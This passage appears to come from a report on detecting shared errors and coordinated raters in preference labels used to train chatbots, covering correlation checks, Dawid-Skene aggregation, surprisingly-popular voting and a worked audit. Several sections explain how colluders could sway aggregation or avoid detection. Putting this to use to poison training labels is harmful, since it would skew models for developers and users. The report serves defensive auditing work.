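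Differences in item difficulty create some correlation between raters' errors, even when the raters judge independently. If two independent raters each get 10% of the easy items wrong and 30% of the hard ones, and half the items are hard, their errors have a correlation of about 0.06 across the whole set. A developer can check for this effect by measuring the correlation separately among easy and hard items. In Kohli's main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

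Karge's conversion between copying and correlation gives a benchmark for the result. For raters who are right 80% of the time, copying becomes harmful once each rater copies the source more than 37.5% of the time. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.14 if the source is as accurate as the raters. The correlation of 0.5 in the opening example would mean that each rater copied the source 71% of the time.

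A low average correlation between raters can hide a group that shares the same errors. If 20 of 100 raters always make the same mistakes and the other 80 are independent, the average correlation across all pairs is only about 0.04. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority's decisions got worse. It therefore helps to check the correlation for every pair of raters as well as the average.

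The answer key may be wrong too. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their trusted answers, and the measured correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But if the staff who wrote the key had watched the same misleading video as the raters, the test would count the shared error as correct. Coordinated raters can also pass by answering honestly on everything except their target, so the known-answer items need to cover the topic under suspicion and look like ordinary work.

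### Changing the raters or the question

When the right answers aren't known, a developer can vary who rates an item. For example, it can let some people choose the item, assign it to others at random, and compare their ratings. If 80% of 40 volunteers preferred response A but only 55% of 100 assigned raters did, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A group may have sought the item out, which is what the solicited-rating check on Community Notes is meant to detect. But the volunteers may also know more about the subject, since nurses, for example, are more likely than other people to pick a medical question. This comparison can't reveal an error that is equally common in both groups.

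Recruiting a second group of raters helps if they make different mistakes from the first, but raters with a different name or employer may still make the same ones. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%, because the small models were also less accurate.

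A group of people may likewise need a different kind of judge. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared people and image-recognition programs on 4,800 pictures, many deliberately blurred by visual noise. The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a program. These figures measure correlation in how strongly the judges leaned towards a label, so they can't be compared with the error correlations in the table.

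A developer can test the effect of instructions by randomly dividing one workforce in two and instructing the halves differently. If OpenAI had told only half of InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, a gap between the halves would have shown how much of the hedging came from that instruction. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of beliefs that both halves already held.

Asking people to label the same pair again, with the responses in the opposite order and the question reworded, catches errors caused by how the pair is presented. A rater who picks the left-hand response both times has contradicted herself. But someone who believes that microwave ovens destroy vitamins will pick the same response on either side, so consistent labels show only that she has a stable opinion. When Kohli changed the wording and the order of options for the AI judges, their effective number stayed between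 2.15 and 2.18. Asking them to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

### Accounts that rate alike

A test for coordinated accounts should measure shared mistakes and unusual choices, because careful raters will agree on most easy items anyway. Comparing every pair in a pool of 1,000 raters takes 499,500 comparisons, so a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 1,000 will produce about 500 false alarms. Preference labels make detection harder because each item has only one wrong answer, which two people can easily choose independently.

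A developer can use correlations between raters' responses to sort a pool into groups that tend to answer alike, but needs outside evidence, such as known-answer items or a rater it already trusts, to tell which group is honest. Published tests may use unrealistically simple colluders. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), the simulated colluders answered every task and all gave the same randomly chosen label. Raters in a campaign focused on one politician would answer normally on thousands of other items, leaving far less evidence of collusion.

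Some methods look for unusual individual raters instead. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) scores each rater by how well other people's labels predict hers. In its simulations, honest raters' scores changed little as the number of adversaries grew. But a rater who reversed 90% of her labels scored about as well as one who reversed 10%, because both were easy to predict. Someone with uncommon but sincere opinions is harder to predict and would score lower than either.

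False alarms can outnumber real colluders even when a detector is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 raters are colluding, and the detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest raters. It will flag 198 honest raters, more than two-thirds of everyone flagged. If most of these honest raters belong to a minority with its own view of the subject, removing everyone flagged will make the pool look more unanimous and less like the public. In Truong and colleagues' simulation of Community Notes, most of the people the filter removed were also honest.

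A developer can limit this harm by temporarily removing a suspicious group to see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the developer may not need to decide whether the group was honest. If it does, the group was influential, but an honest minority can be influential too. The test also misses errors spread evenly through a pool. When Kohli removed the nine AI judges one at a time, six of the removals made the majority more accurate, but none increased the effective number of judges by more than 0.02, so no single model was responsible for the shared errors.

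### Estimating each rater's accuracy

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating raters' accuracy without known answers. They wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model assigns each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. For example, a rater might label 95% of safe responses as safe but also label 30% of dangerous ones as safe.

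The usual algorithm can start by treating the majority answers as correct. It estimates each rater's confusion matrix from those answers, then uses the matrices to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. When there are two possible answers and both are equally common, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters.

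*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, reports results for the method on three sets of labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The method reduced the error rate from 34.9% under majority voting to 30.0% on one dataset, from 21.3% to 12.0% on another and from 10.3% to 7.3% on the third. It needs at least three raters to label enough of the same items, so it would help little with data like InstructGPT's, where most pairs had one label.

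The method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. For example, nine accounts might each be right 80% of the time, but one person runs six of them and enters the same label in all six. If those six choose response B and the other three choose A, the method counts three more votes for B than for A and calculates a 98% chance that B is right. But there are only four separate opinions, three of them for A, so the chance is about 6%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three raters in which assuming independence also leads to near-certainty in the wrong answer, even though every rater's accuracy is known exactly.

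When accuracy is unknown, the algorithm underrates honest dissenters. Suppose six of nine raters have seen a video that misleads them on 30 of 100 items, and the other three are right every time. The majority is wrong on those 30 items, so the algorithm estimates that the six are always right and the three are right only 70% of the time, which is the reverse of their true accuracy. It will then give the three less weight on every other subject.

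One extension sorts raters into groups whose responses are correlated. It then estimates a single opinion for each group and combines these opinions, so the six accounts would count roughly as one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* reports a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, in which this approach was more accurate than methods that ignored the groups.

Balasubramanian and colleagues use models that add a number for each pair of raters, describing how strongly the two tend to vote together. If those tendencies are the same whatever the true answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with corrected weights. If they depend on the true answer, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence. In an extreme case they analyse, every rater is right only half the time, so the votes are useless to a method that assumes independence. But the raters nearly all vote the same way when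 one answer is true and split evenly when the other is, so with enough raters, the level of agreement reveals the true answer.

Balasubramanian and colleagues' method did better than the older ones on three real datasets, but the judges were AI models. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's original method did slightly worse than majority voting on one set of AI judgments (70.7% compared with 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% compared with 88.7%). Reweighting the raters cannot recover a right answer that none of them gave.

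### Answers that are surprisingly popular

When a few raters know the right answer, also asking raters to predict how others will answer may reveal it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people both questions. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that more people choose than the crowd predicted.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Reno is west, but most people say east because most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose 30% know the right answer and realise that few others do, so they predict that 15% of people will say west. The other 70% predict that only 10% will. The average prediction for west is 11.5%, but 30% choose it, so west is surprisingly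 popular and the method selects it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) says that, in theory, surprisingly popular (SP) voting finds the truth in a large enough crowd even when experts are a minority. Prelec and colleagues tested it on groups of 20 to 50 people, according to Nature Asia, with questions on subjects that included state capitals, medical diagnoses and art prices. MIT reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

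Rutchick and colleagues got weaker results when people predicted future events.

| Predictions | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football games, students who did best on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2018 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 US elections, people who did best on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
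| 2018 US elections, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball games, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method helped slightly when people were knowledgeable and hurt when they only thought they were. Most of the differences amount to a few games or elections, so they could be due to chance.

A developer could add the second question to any preference label, and *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings, which InstructGPT's raters produced. But the method can select a false belief whose supporters know they are in the minority. If 10% of raters believe a conspiracy theory and predict that 15% will agree, while everyone else predicts 3%, the method selects the theory because its actual support exceeds the average prediction of about 4%.

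Colluders could exploit this. Suppose 90 honest raters all choose the right response and predict that 10% of people will choose the wrong one. Ten colluders choose the wrong response and predict that nobody else will. The average prediction for the wrong response is 9% and its actual share is 10%, so it wins with a tenth of the votes, whereas a majority vote would require more than half. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes people don't answer strategically, and proposes a version for people who do. The original is therefore safer for finding sincere mistakes in a workforce the developer trusts than for public votes.

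### A hypothesis about stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a cause of shared error that none of these tests was designed to find. People who label data for AI companies may spend long shifts reading about abuse, suicide and violence. The hypothesis is that prolonged strain makes them prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and postpone practical advice. Raters who work for the same contractor under the same conditions might all shift toward this preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say this still needs testing and do not claim that it has affected any particular model. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they found little evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

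Their calculations assume the effect exists. If raters were under strain for 20% of the labels, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, an even split would become 53 to 47 in favour of that response. Strong optimisation could enlarge this small shift. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, too few to measure a three-point shift reliably.

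The most direct of the five predictions is that a rater's preference for comforting responses grows with exposure to distressing material. Only a company with records of individual raters could check that. The other four concern finished models, which outsiders can test. One is that the comforting style should be strongest when users write about grief or loneliness and almost absent when they ask for facts.

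The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times. Programs would measure features of the responses, such as how early each one first validates the user's feelings. A pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Before looking for differences, the researchers would drop any measure that did not match independent human classifications well enough. They would then require the gap between distressing and neutral prompts to vary between the stages by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

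Even a positive result would not show that stress was the cause. Companies may train models to be warm on purpose, and GPT-4o rated Tulu 3's new comparisons, so the pilot would mostly test whether one model can pass the style to another. A company could learn more by randomising the order of work its raters already do. Half the raters would compare a set of ordinary responses before a batch of distressing material, and half would do so afterwards. A difference between the two groups would suggest a short-term effect, but not strain that builds up over months.

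### An audit of 200 labels

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to discuss whether a town should add fluoride to its tap water. Response A recommends it and response B advises against it. The developer collects one label on this pair from each of 200 people, half recruited from a crowdwork site and half invited by post. It shows them the responses in random order, then asks them factual questions about the plan and unrelated subjects.

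Of the crowd workers, 70 prefer B, compared with 45 of the people invited by post. In the pooled data, 57.5% prefer B, which gives a fitted score difference of 0.30 in its favour. If the labels are independent, the gap of 25 points between the sources is 3.7 standard errors. If labels within each source have a correlation of 0.1, the gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and a new batch from the same two sources might show no gap. The developer can't estimate that correlation from one batch per source, so it should recruit several smaller batches on different days.

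The gap doesn't show which source is closer to the truth, or why they differ. Further checks could point to one of three explanations.

| Check | Coordination | Shared persuasion | Real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and account records | 30 of the labels for B come from new accounts within one hour | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Factual questions | The 30 accounts give the same wrong answers, even on unrelated subjects | Most people who prefer B make the same mistake about the plan | Supporters of A and B do equally well |
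| Correcting the mistake for a random half of new raters | Coordinated accounts still choose B | B's share falls | B's share hardly changes |

In the first case, all 30 new accounts chose B. If they had been a random sample of the crowd workers, the chance of that would be about one in 44,000. Without them, B's share among crowd workers falls from 70% to 57%, and the whole pool splits 85 to 85. Identical mistakes on unrelated questions would be much stronger evidence of coordination than the timing alone, which could have an innocent explanation, such as a teacher sending a class to the site.

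Suppose a popular video greatly overstated how much fluoride the town plans to add. To test for shared persuasion, the developer recruits 200 more crowd workers and tells a random half the correct amount. If 70 of the uninformed half choose B but only 50 of the informed half do, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors, and the mistake probably affected the workers' choices. The developer should also show the uninformed half an equally long fact that has no bearing on the choice, in case people are simply reacting to any official-looking message.

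If raters know the facts and still disagree, they may be weighing values differently. Some people object to treating everybody's water without individual consent, and correcting a figure won't change their objection. The difference between the sources might then come from who uses the crowdwork site. Comparing people of similar age and background could show this, but the developer would still have to decide whose view the chatbot should follow.

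Some cases would look the same in these data. If the video had reached both groups equally, both might have preferred B by 70 to 30, and comparing the sources would not have revealed the mistake. The factual questions could still expose it, but only if the developer thought to ask about the amount of fluoride. A campaign might also have persuaded people with the video and then sent them to the site, making their labels both sincere and coordinated. Colluders who learned the facts and spread their labels over several weeks would be indistinguishable from people who object on principle. A small bloc is even harder to find, because five colluders among the people invited by post could move that group's result by at most five percentage points, about as much as it would typically vary by chance.
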